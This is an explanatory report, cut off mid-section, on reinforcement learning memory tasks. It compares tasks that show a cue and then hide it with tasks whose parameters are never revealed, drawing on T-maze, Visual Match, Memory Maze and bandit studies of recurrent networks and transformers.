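# Memory tasks that show a cue and hide it, and tasks that never reveal their parameters: which of them produce agents that learn from reward?

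## What are the two kinds of memory task?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number that scores the outcome, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. In some tasks, the right action depends on a fact that the program cannot see when it acts, so it needs a memory. There are two kinds of these memory tasks. In the first, the program sees the fact early on and has to remember it. In the second, it never sees the fact and has to infer it from the results of its actions.

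A T-shaped maze can be used for both kinds of task. A simulated animal walks up a corridor and turns left or right at the junction. Food lies at the end of one arm and stays on the same side for ten visits. The experimenter then tosses a coin to choose the side again, wipes the animal's memory, and starts another ten. In one version, a sign at the entrance reads "left" or "right" on the first visit of each ten, and the experimenter then removes it. The other version has no sign, so the animal tries an arm, finds food or nothing, and chooses again on the next visit. By the third visit, a well-trained animal walks straight to the food in either version, so someone who watched only that visit could not tell which version it was.

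Both mazes exist in the literature, with small differences. Bakker's *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001) uses a maze with a sign. Only the program's observation at the starting square encodes the side of the goal. A correct turn at the junction gives a reward of 4, a wrong turn gives −0.1, and either turn ends the run. Blynel's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning-Like Abilities for Robots* (2003) uses a maze without a sign, for a simulated wheeled robot. The reward zone stayed in one arm for five visits. When that was not the arm the robot tried by default, a successful robot searched the maze on the first visit and drove directly to the zone on the other four.

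### The basic terms

An agent is the program that acts. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into its next action, and reward is the score it receives. The task parameter is the fact that differs from one run to the next and determines which actions are right; in the maze, it is which side the food is on. A trial is one decision with its own outcome, such as one visit. An episode is the stretch over which the task parameter stays fixed and the agent keeps its memory, here all ten visits. An episode can also contain a single trial, as in Bakker's task. Other authors use these terms differently. Blynel calls the longer stretch an epoch, and *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2024) uses "trial" for a span of several episodes, nearly the reverse of the usage here.

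The agents in question are neural networks, and a neural network can hold information in two places. Its weights are the strengths of the connections between its units. Training changes them slowly, often over thousands of episodes, and they persist from one episode to the next. Its activations are the momentary values of the units, which change at every step. The memory state is whatever the network carries from step to step within an episode. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, write it for a recurrent network (one that feeds its own activations back into itself) as

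m_t = μ(o_t, a_t, m_{t−1}),

where o_t is the current observation, a_t the action and μ a function that training shapes. The new memory state depends on the old one and on what has just happened. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, has no such loop and looks back over a window of its past inputs, called its context.

Blynel's robot makes the difference between weights and activations easy to see, because its memory state was small enough to inspect. At the end of a first trial, one hidden neuron had a state of −1.27 when the reward was on the left and 2.11 when it was on the right. Blynel then set that neuron's starting value by hand and ran the robot again. The robot turned left every time when the value was below −0.3, and right when it was above −0.1. The connections were identical in all these runs, so the neuron's activation stored the side of the reward,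 while the weights stored the rule for using it.

A network learns such a rule only if training varies the task parameter. *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual procedure. At the start of each episode, the experimenter draws a new task from a fixed distribution and resets the network's internal state. The agent chooses its actions based on everything that has happened so far in the episode, and training adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over all episodes. In the maze, a coin toss changes the answer every ten visits, so the weights can only store a way of dealing with either answer. If the resulting agent adapts quickly to a new task from the distribution, researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning, or meta-RL.

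To test for this, the experimenter switches training off (the frozen-weights condition) and gives the agent new episodes. If the agent still does better on its tenth trial than on its first, the improvement must come from its memory state, since nothing else in the agent has changed.

### What separates the designs

In a cue task, also called a cue-then-hide task, an observation shows the agent the task parameter before the agent has to act on it. In a hidden-parameter task, also called a never-revealed task, no observation shows the parameter, so the agent must infer it from the consequences of its actions, above all from reward.

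Some tasks are harder to classify. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) uses a "passive" maze, where the agent starts on the square with the sign, and an "active" one, where it must first step away from the corridor to reach that square. The active maze is harder to learn, but it is still a cue task because an observation shows the agent the correct side. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) uses a hidden-parameter task, a five-by-five grid with a reward at a fixed location that the agent cannot see while it explores. At test, both the location and the look of the squares are new.

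A single environment can also move from one design to the other. Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026), in *LatentGym*, have language models play a series of guessing games in which the target is supposedly any whole number from 1 to 1,000. In fact the targets come from a small set that stays the same across the series, for instance 137 and 793. The prompt may disclose this regularity in full, hint that there is one, or leave it out. With full disclosure the model has the task parameter in front of it, and with none it has to notice that the same numbers keep returning. (The text of the prompt can stay in view, so the disclosed version shows the fact without hiding it again.)

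The two designs often appear in the same benchmark collections because both are partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the current observation and action predict the next observation and reward as well as the full history would. In a POMDP, the history improves the prediction. Bakker's agent, for example, receives the same code, 010, at the junction whether the goal is to the left or the right. In Ni and colleagues' passive maze, the best policy that uses only the current observation earns an expected 0.5, against 1.0 for the best policy with memory. The junction in the unsigned maze also looks the same on every visit, so an agent without memory finds the food half the time on average, however many visits it has made.

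The two kinds of task require different information in the agent's history. In the signed maze, the first observation sets the probability that the food is on the left to 1 or 0, and nothing the agent does later changes it. In the unsigned maze, the probability stays at one half until the agent reaches the end of an arm, so the network needs the outcome as an input. Ni and colleagues define a history as a list of observations and actions, which is enough for a maze with a sign. Wang and colleagues also include past rewards, because the agent in their tasks has no other evidence to act on. Blynel's robot detected the reward through a floor sensor that switched on inside the reward zone.

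A hidden-parameter task can also require inference without requiring memory. Tao and colleagues discuss a version of the game Battleship, in which a player fires at squares on a grid to sink hidden ships. If the agent observes only whether its last shot hit, it must remember where it has fired. If the screen displays all past hits and misses, the agent doesn't need memory, but it must still infer where the ships are. A poor score on the version that shows only the last result could therefore mean weak memory or weak inference.

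Cherepanov and colleagues also think that "memory" has covered too many things, but they divide tasks differently. They separate Memory Decision-Making, where an agent uses information from earlier in the same episode of one environment, from meta-RL, where it carries something over from other episodes or other environments. This report instead divides tasks by where the information comes from. The two criteria usually sort tasks the same way, but they can differ on a maze that has a sign and is visited ten times. If each visit counts as an episode in Cherepanov and colleagues' sense, the task is meta-RL, even though the agent could learn everything it needed from the sign at the start. The source of the information looks like the better criterion for predicting whether an agent will learn from reward, because it determines whether the agent has any use for its rewards.

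### Recall and adaptation

An agent recalls when it acts on a fact it observed earlier in the episode. It adapts when it uses the outcomes of its own actions to improve within an episode, while its weights stay frozen. An agent that recalls the sign in the maze is right on all ten visits, so its score doesn't change. In the maze without a sign, an agent that adapts is right half the time at first and nearly always afterwards.

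The unsigned maze is a weak example of adaptation, however. The agent learns all it needs on its first visit, and after that it only has to remember what happened. This still counts as adaptation under the definition, because the information came from an outcome of the agent's own choice, but remembering it takes only one bit, which Blynel's agent stored in a single neuron.

Bandit problems demand more of an agent because it has to combine several outcomes, none of which is enough to identify the right choice. A bandit is a row of levers, called arms, that pay out at different unknown rates. In one of Wang and colleagues' versions, one of two arms pays 75% of the time and the other 25%. Suppose each arm is equally likely to be the better one and the agent keeps pulling the left arm. A payout raises the probability that left is better from 0.5 to 0.75, and a second payout raises it to 0.9,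 but a payout followed by a miss returns it to 0.5. Most of the interest in hidden-parameter tasks comes from cases like this one.

Blynel and Floreano (2003), in *Exploring the T-Maze*, call the behaviour of such robots "learning-like". The term is useful because it describes what an observer can measure and leaves open whether the network contains a learning algorithm. An agent with learning-like behaviour tries out the options early in the episode, does better over successive trials, and switches to another option when a choice fails.

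Mittal and colleagues illustrate the guessing game with a player who needs nine turns to find the first number, by repeatedly halving the range, and one turn to find the tenth. They measure improvement as the reward on the last task minus the reward on the first. To separate how well an agent gathers useful evidence from how well it uses that evidence, they also let one agent play the early tasks and give its whole record to another, which plays the rest.

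In an easier task of Blynel's, the robot has to change course. It moves along a line with a reward zone at one end. After three of the six trials, the zone switches ends while the robot keeps its memory. (This is an exception to the rule that the task parameter stays fixed within an episode.) One evolved robot went left by default. When the floor sensor stayed off after the switch, it reversed and drove to the other end, and on the remaining trials it went there directly.

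A rising score doesn't prove that an agent is adapting, because the rise might not depend on outcomes. Wang and colleagues checked this by removing only the reward from their network's inputs, and performance fell to chance on all their bandit tasks. In the signed maze, an experimenter could check by putting up a false sign. An agent that only recalls the sign would walk to the empty arm ten times, while an agent that also adapts would soon try the other arm.

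### The claim to test

The claim is that only hidden-parameter tasks reliably produce agents that adapt. The rough argument is that an agent given a trustworthy cue can earn full reward while ignoring the results of its own actions, so training doesn't teach it to use them. Without a cue, an agent that ignores its results gets less food on every later visit. The claim combines two assertions, that hidden-parameter tasks reliably produce agents that adapt and that other tasks do not, and either could be false while the other is true.

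Blynel's results give some reason to doubt that agents trained on hidden-parameter tasks reliably adapt. In the T-maze, six of ten runs reached the full score of 20, and the other four stopped at around 16. A robot that always turned the same way would collect roughly half the points, so the weaker runs probably adapted in part. The set-up strongly favoured adaptation, because the robot had time to search the whole maze only on the first trial, and on later trials a poison zone in the wrong arm ended its life. In the easier task, the controllers collected reward at one end only, until Blynel added a penalty for doing so. Blynel evolved these networks by copying the best performers with random changes, so the numbers may not carry over to agents trained by reinforcement learning.

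*Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, implies that cue tasks should also produce agents that learn from reward. It lists four ingredients for meta-RL: observations that correlate with reward, observations that correlate with the agent's past actions, a memory state that persists, and training on a distribution of tasks. None of these requires the task parameter to be hidden, so a maze with a sign showing the cue can have all four. The post concludes that ordinary training conditions make meta-RL "pretty much inevitable" in most interesting settings. This inference looks weak, because the ingredients make adaptation possible but don't ensure that it earns more reward. The post also concedes that the boundary between meta-RL and an agent "merely adapting during a task" is blurred, so part of the disagreement may be about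 terminology.

Bakker's maze ends after one turn at the junction, so an agent trained there has no second trial in which to respond to a mistake. If it failed to adapt, that would not be evidence that the sign was responsible. A fair comparison needs a cue task and a hidden-parameter task that have the same number of trials per episode and that both include the reward among the agent's inputs.

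## How do cue-then-hide tasks work, and how well do agents remember the cue?

Bakker's T-maze, which has a sign on its starting square, is about the simplest cue task in reinforcement learning, and many later ones are variations on it. The agent has to remember one bit, left or right, from the first step to the last. Bakker used the maze to test the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with gates that help it hold a value over many steps. His longest episodes took 70 steps, according to Ni and colleagues.

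Later tasks keep this structure but change the details. In TMaze Long Noise, the agent can only move forward until it reaches the junction, and its observations contain random noise. In one version of Reacher, a robot arm has to touch a target whose position appears only on the first step. In Mortar Mayhem, the agent sees five commands and then has to carry them out in order.

Passive Visual Match, a task in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018), adds a distraction. In each episode, the agent first sees a colour, then spends 30 seconds collecting apples that give an immediate reward. Finally, it faces several colours and earns a bonus for going to the one it saw at the start. The apples give no information about the colour, so the agent has to hold the colour in its memory state while it collects them.

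In Active Visual Match, the coloured square is somewhere in a two-room environment, and the agent has to find it during the first phase. This small change made the task much harder to learn. In the main setting, each apple was worth five points, and the variance of the reward from apples was 630, which is a standard deviation of about 25 points, or five apples. An agent that happens to look at the square gets its bonus half a minute later, and the variation in apple reward makes it hard to learn that looking helped. Three comparison agents with different memory designs failed to learn to look for the square.

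The agent that succeeded used a method called Temporal Value Transport, which takes the reward the agent predicts at a moment in the last phase and adds it directly to the reward at a moment in the first phase, skipping the apples in between. The agent is then rewarded immediately for looking at the square.

### Memory length and credit assignment length

The two versions of Visual Match differ in the delay between an action and its consequences, but the agent must remember the colour for almost the same length of time in both. Ni and colleagues define one quantity for the delay and another for how long the agent must remember.

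Memory length concerns how far back the relevant information lies. Write h_{1:t} for the history up to step t, a_t for the action and r_t for the reward. The reward memory length of a task is the smallest n for which

E[r_t | h_{1:t}, a_t] = E[r_t | h_{t−n+1:t}, a_t]

holds at every step, for every history and action. In words, the last n observations predict the reward as well as the whole history does. The transition memory length is the same quantity for predicting the next observation. The policy memory length is the number of recent observations on which an agent's choice of action really depends.

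Ni and colleagues prove that the best policy never needs a longer memory than the larger of the reward and transition memory lengths. If several policies are equally good, this applies to the one with the shortest memory. The value of an action is the sum of the rewards that will follow it, and the history affects that sum only by affecting future rewards and observations. If the history from more than n steps ago affects neither, it can't change which action is best.

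However, the bound can be loose. In a task called Repeat First, the agent earns reward by repeating the first thing it observed, which may be 831 steps back, but it can do this with a memory of two steps by copying its own last action.

Credit assignment length concerns how far ahead the benefit of a good action lies. Let G_n(h, a) be the expected total reward over the next n steps if the agent takes action a after history h and then follows its policy. Let a* be an action that is best in the long run. The credit assignment length after that history is the smallest n for which

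G_n(h, a*) > G_n(h, a′)

for every action a′ that is not best in the long run. For a whole task, Ni and colleagues take the worst case among the histories that an optimal policy visits, and if there are several optimal policies they use the one with the smallest worst case.

They built their two T-mazes to separate memory length from credit assignment length. In the passive maze, an episode lasts T steps, and the agent has just enough time to walk T−1 squares to the junction and turn. At each step in the corridor, the reward is 0 if the agent is on schedule and −1/(T−1) if it is behind. Reaching the goal on the last step earns a reward of 1. A wasted move or a wrong turn therefore lowers the reward immediately, so the credit assignment length is 1. The correct turn depends on the first observation, so the memory length is T.

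In the active maze, the sign is one square to the left of the start, and the junction is to the right. The schedule allows for the detour, so an agent that reads the sign first and one that heads straight for the junction both get zero reward on every step but the last. On that step, the agent that read the sign can expect a reward of 1, and the other 0.5. The benefit of the first move appears only when n reaches T, so both lengths are T.

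Ni and colleagues also estimated the lengths for existing tasks. The figures below are for an optimal policy, and T is the length of the episode.

| Task | Longest episode used (steps) | Memory length | Credit assignment length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakker's T-maze | 70 | T | T |
| Passive T-maze | 1,500 | T | 1 |
| Active T-maze | 500 | T | T |
| Passive Visual Match | 1,030 | T | at most 18 |
| Active Visual Match | 600 | T | T |
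| Memory Maze, 15×15 | 4,000 | long | at most 225 |
| Numpad | 500 | long | short |

Bakker's maze has a long credit assignment length even though its sign is on the starting square. The agent receives no immediate penalty for walking the wrong way down the corridor, so a wasted move reduces its reward only later.

Unlike the other tasks in this table, Numpad is a hidden-parameter task. The agent has to press a set of pads in an order that changes every episode and that it is never told. It gets a reward of 1 for pressing the right next pad, and after a wrong press it has to start again. Even so, Numpad's two lengths are similar to those of Memory Maze and Passive Visual Match. The lengths measure how far apart the important events are, so an agent that was shown a fact 400 steps ago has the same memory length as one that worked it out 400 steps ago. They help explain why a task is hard to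 learn, but they don't show whether an agent has to learn from reward.

### How LSTMs and transformers scored in 2023

Ni and colleagues then compared LSTMs with transformers, training ten agents with different random seeds in each condition. Both networks had a hidden size of 128 and a context that covered the entire episode. The agents received observations and actions as input, but not rewards.

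In the passive T-maze, the transformers solved every length tested, from 50 steps to 1,500. Ni and colleagues thought this was probably a record for the longest memory in reinforcement learning. The LSTMs began to struggle at 250 steps, where their average return fell below 0.5. An agent that forgot the sign but reached the junction and guessed would still average 0.5, so some of the LSTM agents were probably also failing to get down the corridor on time.

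Getting down the corridor is hard during training because agents take occasional random actions to explore, and one wrong move makes the goal unreachable. Ni and colleagues lowered the rate of random actions to 1/T by the end of exploration, where T is the number of steps in an episode. The chance of an episode with no random action is then (1 − 1/T)^T, or about 37% for long corridors. With a fixed rate of 1%, the chance would be about three in ten million for a corridor of 1,500 steps.

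Passive Visual Match gave much worse results. In the version Ni and colleagues used, the agent moves on a 7×11 grid, sees only the 5×5 squares around it, and chooses among three colours at the end. Beyond a memory length of about 120 steps, the transformers did slightly better than the LSTMs, but both had success rates close to one in three, the rate expected from guessing. The transformers still earned far more total reward at lengths of 750 and 1,000, but this was because they collected more apples, not because they remembered the colour better.

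Ni and colleagues point to a weak incentive to remember the colour. A longer second phase offers more apples, so the bonus for the right colour becomes a smaller share of the total reward and has less influence on training. Limited memory seems an unlikely cause, because a choice among three colours takes about 1.6 bits and the same kind of network had kept one bit for 1,500 steps. The images may also have made the task harder, and the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the incentive.

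In the active T-maze, both transformers and LSTMs failed once the episode reached 250 steps. The transformers could remember for that long, and their above-zero returns indicate that they were reaching the junction, so Ni and colleagues conclude that the agents never learned to make the detour to the sign. Transformers did better than LSTMs at around 100 steps, and adding layers improved their scores there but not at 250. The same thing happened in Key-to-Door, where the agent must pick up a key early on to open a door much later. That task requires little memory but long-term credit assignment.

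### Why longer corridors are harder

The sign in a T-maze carries one bit whether the corridor has five squares or 1,500. In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation Under Partial Observability*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate the least information that a network's memory must carry to reproduce a given expert's behaviour. They group histories that can share a memory state. Two histories with the same current observation can share a state if they call for the same action now and after any sequence of events that could follow both. The entropy of the groups, given the current observation, is the minimum number of bits, provided that this rule sorts the histories into non-overlapping groups, as it does in the T-maze.

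One of their examples is a robot that sees which side to grasp an object from and which slot to put it in, and then waits. Neither fact affects what the robot does while it waits, but it must remember both, which takes two bits of memory. It needs one bit after the grasp and none after the placement. In a T-maze with R possible cues, the agent needs log₂ R bits for the whole corridor, regardless of its length.

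Longer corridors don't require a bigger memory, so if agents do worse in them, the reason is that training fails to produce the memory. Li and colleagues tested how often training succeeds. Their networks learned by imitating the recorded actions of a scripted expert. They limited what each network could carry from one step to the next to a single code with 16 possible values. They trained eight seeds per condition and counted a seed as successful if its code kept the cue at every step of the corridor and it made the correct turn.

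| Cue | 5 squares | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bit | 8 of 8 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Two bits | 6 of 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The decline is clear for the two-bit cue but less regular for the one-bit cue. With eight seeds, the difference between three successes and five means little.

Li and colleagues also ran Ni and colleagues' passive T-maze unchanged. With the tiny memory, one seed of eight solved it at a corridor length of 10, one at 20, and none at 50 or 100. They compared this memory with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a relative of the LSTM, that had a memory state of 128 continuous numbers. All eight GRU seeds solved the maze up to a length of 50, and seven did at 100. When Li and colleagues shrank the GRU's state to eight or four numbers, no seed solved lengths of 20 or more. The smaller GRUs also had smaller input and output layers, so memory size may not explain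 the difference.

These results suggest that a network with spare capacity is easier to train even when the task needs only one bit. Another experiment by Li and colleagues also supports this, using a task that requires exactly eight memory states. Of 24 runs at each memory size, none succeeded with eight states, 15 succeeded with 16 states, and 23 succeeded with 24 states.

The tiny memory did much better when Li and colleagues added a second training objective, in which the network had to predict the expert's action at a random later step. The number of seeds that solved the passive T-maze rose to eight at a length of 10, seven at 20 and five at 50, though still none succeeded at 100. The improvement makes sense because the expert always walks straight ahead in the corridor, so a network that has forgotten the sign makes no errors until the junction. Ordinary imitation therefore provides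 no training signal for remembering the sign until an error many steps later, while the prediction objective provides one at every step. Li and colleagues caution that the result doesn't identify a single cause.

They found a similar decline in the memory chain, a task from the bsuite collection in which the agent sees a few bits, which are then hidden, and must report one of them at the end. With a one-bit chain and ordinary imitation, seven of eight seeds succeeded at a delay of 10 steps, four at 30 and none at 100. None of the 32 runs with two or three bits and a delay of 100 succeeded, including those with the prediction objective.

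This is consistent with the transformers' success at 1,500 steps. A transformer with the whole episode in its context only has to learn to look back at the first observation, while a recurrent network has to preserve the sign at every step. In Li and colleagues' robot tasks, networks with access to the full history recovered the required decisions where the small recurrent memories often failed.

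### Memory Maze: what the agent sees and what it must find

Because a T-maze tests only whether an agent can remember a bit or two, Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner (2022) designed Memory Maze to require several pieces of information at once (*Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*). Each episode puts the agent in a new three-dimensional maze with three to six coloured objects. The border of the agent's view shows the colour of the object it should go to next. Touching that object earns a reward of 1 and changes the border to the colour of a new, randomly chosen target. Touching the wrong object does nothing. The walls and objects stay in place for the whole episode, which lasts 1,000 steps in the smallest maze (9×9) and 4,000 in the largest (15×15).

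In Memory Maze, the agent has to remember the layout of the maze and the positions of the objects. No early observation gives it these, so it has to explore. The colour of the border resembles a cue, but the agent doesn't have to remember it because it stays in view until the agent reaches the target. Memory Maze is therefore not a pure cue task. It also differs from a typical hidden-parameter task, because the agent can see walls and objects when it gets close to them and needn't infer anything from reward.

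The distinction affects how to interpret the scores, because performance in Memory Maze improves within an episode. Pasukonis and colleagues recorded one person playing ten episodes at each maze size. The player collected the first few rewards slowly and later ones much faster, and the slow period lasted longer in larger mazes. An agent that improves this way with frozen weights is adapting in the sense used here, since what it sees depends on where it has chosen to walk. But it could improve without using its rewards, because the reward for touching a red object while the border is red gives it no information about the maze that it couldn't already see.

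The 2022 study tested two agents, Dreamer and IMPALA, which did well in small mazes and badly in large ones. Dreamer learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and trains its policy on imagined sequences from that model. Its best version carried its memory state over from one training segment to the next. IMPALA has no world model. *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (2024) introduces a newer agent, R2I, which replaces Dreamer's recurrent network with a state-space model that handles long sequences more efficiently. The paper reports that R2I surpassed the human score in the three smaller mazes after 400 million steps of training.

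Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte (2026) report the highest scores in *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, and they also reran R2I. The table gives the average number of targets reached per episode. The "oracle" knows the whole maze from the start and always takes the shortest path.

| | 9×9 | 11×11 | 13×13 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 34.8 | 58.0 | 74.5 | 87.7 |
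| Human player | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| IMPALA, 100 million steps (2022) | 23.4 | 28.2 | 27.5 | 17.7 |
| Best Dreamer, 100 million steps (2022) | 33.2 | 31.4 | 21.4 | 5.6 |
| R2I, 400 million steps | 33.7 | 52.3 | 60.1 | 42.0 |
| R2I with training at test time | 33.8 | 52.4 | 63.0 | 54.1 |

In the largest maze, R2I reaches about 62% of the human score on its own and about 80% with the new method. The human score comes from a single person, so R2I's higher score in the 13×13 maze is weak evidence that it outperforms people in general.

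The last row of the table also breaks the frozen-weights condition, because Burchi and colleagues kept training the agent during the test episode. The agent starts each episode with the weights from ordinary training and updates them at every step on a mixture of old experience and experience from the current maze. It therefore learns a slightly different world model and policy for each maze, which it discards afterwards. The gain grew over the episode, and by step 4,000 in the largest maze the agent was collecting reward 53.7% faster than R2I without the updates. In a simplified two-dimensional maze, the same number of extra updates on old experience alone made almost no difference (171.7 against 171.6), so the benefit comes from training on the current episode's experience and not from the extra computation.

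An agent of this kind learns from reward at test time, since its updates include learning to predict reward. But Burchi and colleagues supplied the learning algorithm by hand, so their result doesn't show whether training on Memory Maze would produce a network that learns from reward through its memory state. The frozen R2I is the relevant agent for that question.

Pasukonis and colleagues also tested what a trained world model remembered by freezing it and training a second network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal state. In the second half of an episode in the small maze, the reconstruction got 94.0% of the wall layout right, compared with 84.1% for a model without memory and 80.8% for a constant guess. In the large maze it got 80.5%, compared with 78.7% without memory. These results fit Dreamer's near-perfect score in small mazes and its much lower score in large ones.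 Separately, training Dreamer to predict the positions of the objects raised its score in the large maze from 5.6 to 14.7, which is further evidence that memory was limiting its performance.

### What a perfect score is evidence of

A score is evidence of memory only if an agent without memory would do worse. Tao and colleagues call a task "memory improvable" when agents with more information about its state outperform agents with less, other things being equal. This property is central to POBAX, their 2025 collection of partially observable tasks. The passive T-maze is clearly memory improvable, since an agent without memory can only guess.

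Scores on some popular memory tasks depend on more than memory. In one family, the experimenter hides either the positions or the velocities of a simulated walking body. Tao and colleagues found that recurrent agents given this partial information often beat agents without memory that could see everything, so the type of network affected the scores more than the missing information did. They also found that training settings can change the results a lot. In one maze, running 256 copies of the environment in parallel instead of 64 generally improved performance, with the same total amount of experience. A poor score on a cue task may therefore reflect the settings rather than a weak memory.

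A perfect score in the passive T-maze is easier to interpret, because it means the agent kept one bit for the length of the corridor and used it at the junction. With four equally likely cues, it would have kept two bits. The agent also learned to use an observation that had no effect on its behaviour for hundreds of steps, which is difficult, as the failures at long delays show.

An agent can score perfectly without using reward at test time. Ni and colleagues' transformers reached the goal at the end of 1,500 steps with no reward among their inputs, so they could not have learned from it during the episode. Li and colleagues' GRU learned the same maze by copying an expert and received no reward in training or at test.

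Adding the reward to the agent's inputs wouldn't change much in these tasks. The penalties in the corridor depend only on whether the agent is on schedule, and the apples in Visual Match are worth the same whatever the colour was. The only reward that shows whether the agent chose correctly comes too late to use, as in Bakker's maze, so being able to learn from mistakes wouldn't improve an agent's score.

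## How do agents trained on many bandits learn to learn from reward?

In a bandit problem, an agent can learn only from its own rewards. *Procedural generation of meta-reinforcement learning tasks* (Miconi, 2023) describes the two-armed version as a decision problem with one state, an empty observation and two actions that both lead back to the same state. Only the arms' payout rates differ between episodes.

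Wang and colleagues showed in 2016 that reinforcement learning can train a recurrent network to find the better arm of a new bandit without changing its weights. Duan, Schulman and colleagues reported almost the same method that year in *RL²*, named for using one reinforcement learning algorithm to produce another.

### The training loop

Both groups use the procedure described earlier, so each episode starts with a new bandit and a fresh memory state. From the second trial on, the network receives its last action and reward as inputs. These change its memory state, which affects its next choice. After one or more episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that choices followed by more reward than expected become more likely.

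During training, the network receives the reward as an input, and the training algorithm uses it as the score to maximise. At test the weights are frozen, so the reward can affect behaviour only as an input.

Training makes the network sensitive to that input because using it increases reward, even on the second trial. Suppose each arm's reward probability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent pulls the left arm first. The chance that the left arm gives a reward on the next pull is 2/3 if it gave one on the first, and 1/3 if it didn't. The right arm's chance is 1/2 in both cases. An agent that stays after a reward and switches after a miss has an average chance of 7/12 of being rewarded on the second trial, while one that ignores the outcome has a chance of 1/2. Over many bandits, training strengthens the response that earns more reward. It can't strengthen a preference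 for left or right, because neither arm is better on average.

Wang and colleagues use an LSTM and also give it the trial number. Duan and colleagues use a GRU and add a signal that marks the end of each round. (They call the whole stretch on one bandit a "trial" and a single pull an "episode", the reverse of the terms used here.) Neither group adds a bonus for trying unfamiliar arms at test. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, explains that exploration is implicit in the objective because training maximises the total reward over the whole stretch, so the agent benefits from finding out early what it can use later.

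### Two independent arms

In Wang and colleagues' first experiment, the two payout rates were independent and uniform between 0 and 1. They trained networks with 48 LSTM units for 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls each, then froze the weights and tested the networks on 300 new bandits.

They measured performance by regret, the expected reward lost by not choosing the best arm:

R_T = Σ_t (μ* − μ_{a_t}),

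where μ* is the payout rate of the better arm and μ_{a_t} that of the arm chosen on trial t. If the arms pay 80% and 30%, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.5, whether or not it happens to pay. In this experiment, the arms differ by 1/3 on average, so an agent that guesses on every trial has an expected regret of about 16.7 per episode.

Wang and colleagues compared the networks with three standard bandit algorithms:

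- UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to each arm's average payout and picks the arm with the highest sum. The bonus is larger for arms with few pulls.
- Thompson sampling draws a plausible payout rate for each arm from its current belief and picks the arm with the highest draw.
- The Gittins index gives each arm a single number that combines its expected payout with the value of what a pull would teach, and picks the highest.

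The networks had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling, and higher regret than the Gittins index.

The first part of this result is less impressive than it sounds. As Duan and colleagues point out, researchers designed most of these algorithms to keep regret low in the very long run, which leaves some room to do better in short episodes. UCB also doesn't use the distribution of payout rates, which the networks had two million pulls to learn. The Gittins index is harder to beat. It is optimal when the game never ends and later rewards count for less. For a fixed number of pulls it is still very good, but another strategy can do slightly better.

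The regret figures come from selected networks. Wang and colleagues tried 100 random combinations of learning rate and discount factor (the weight that training gives to later rewards). They chose the best five using half of the test episodes and reported the average of those five on the other half. Luck at test can't explain the good scores, because the episodes used for scoring were not used for selection. The result shows what the method can produce, but it is weak evidence of how often it does so. The other 95 runs may have done worse because of poor settings or because training is unreliable, and we can't tell which from the average of the top five.

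### Performance without the reward input

Wang and colleagues found that without the reward input, their networks fell to chance on every bandit task, including the easiest one, where one arm pays 90% of the time and the other 10%. They found the same in a two-stage decision task.

No agent could have done better than chance in this condition. The network still received its last action and the trial number, but neither depends on the payout rates, so it could only play a fixed or random sequence of arms. The control therefore confirms that the task contained no other clue to the better arm, such as its being on the left more often. The same type of network does well with the reward input, so all of its advantage over guessing must come from the rewards it received during the episode.

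Ni and colleagues' transformers, on the other hand, solved the passive T-maze without a reward input. This is the clearest contrast between the two designs, but it only concerns what the tasks require. It doesn't show whether an agent trained with both a cue and a reward input would also learn to use its rewards.

### Correlated arms

In the next experiment, the two payout rates always added up to 100%, so a miss on the left arm was evidence for the right arm. Wang and colleagues trained separate agents on four versions of this task. The rates were 10% and 90% in the easy version, 25% and 75% in the medium, and 40% and 60% in the hard. In the uniform version, one arm's rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. They then tested every agent on all four versions and on bandits whose arms had independent rates.

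On bandits with correlated arms, agents trained on correlated arms performed about as well as the Gittins index and better than agents trained on independent arms. On bandits with independent arms, they did worse than the agents trained on independent arms. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and five colleagues, 2018) compares two networks on a bandit with reward rates of 25% and 75%. The network trained on correlated arms identified the better arm faster than the one trained on independent arms.

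An agent that has learned to assume correlated arms can do badly when the arms are independent. With correlated arms, it should count payouts on the left and misses on the right as evidence for left, count the other two outcomes as evidence for right, and choose the side with more evidence. If it applies this rule to independent arms that pay out 60% and 90% of the time, and starts on the 60% arm, it will see more payouts than misses and will probably stay there, although the other arm is much better.

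This counting rule is optimal for all four correlated versions. They differ only in how much evidence each outcome provides, and this doesn't affect which arm is the better choice. In the easy version, one payout raises the odds that an arm is the better one from 1:1 to 9:1. The medium version needs a lead of two outcomes to reach the same odds, and the hard version needs a lead of six. An agent that learned the rule perfectly on one version would therefore also be optimal on the others.

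In practice, the agents did not all transfer equally well. Those trained on the easy and medium versions did well on the uniform one, and those trained on the medium version did as well on the hard test as agents trained on the hard version, or slightly better. Agents trained on the hard version transferred relatively poorly. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be because the original problem was difficult. The shared optimal rule supports this explanation, because correctly learning to expect hard bandits would not have harmed these agents on easier ones. Their training probably left them with an imperfect rule.

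Correlated arms don't require exploration, because both arms are equally informative. The agent can always choose the one that currently looks better and learn just as much as it would from the other.

### Paying for information

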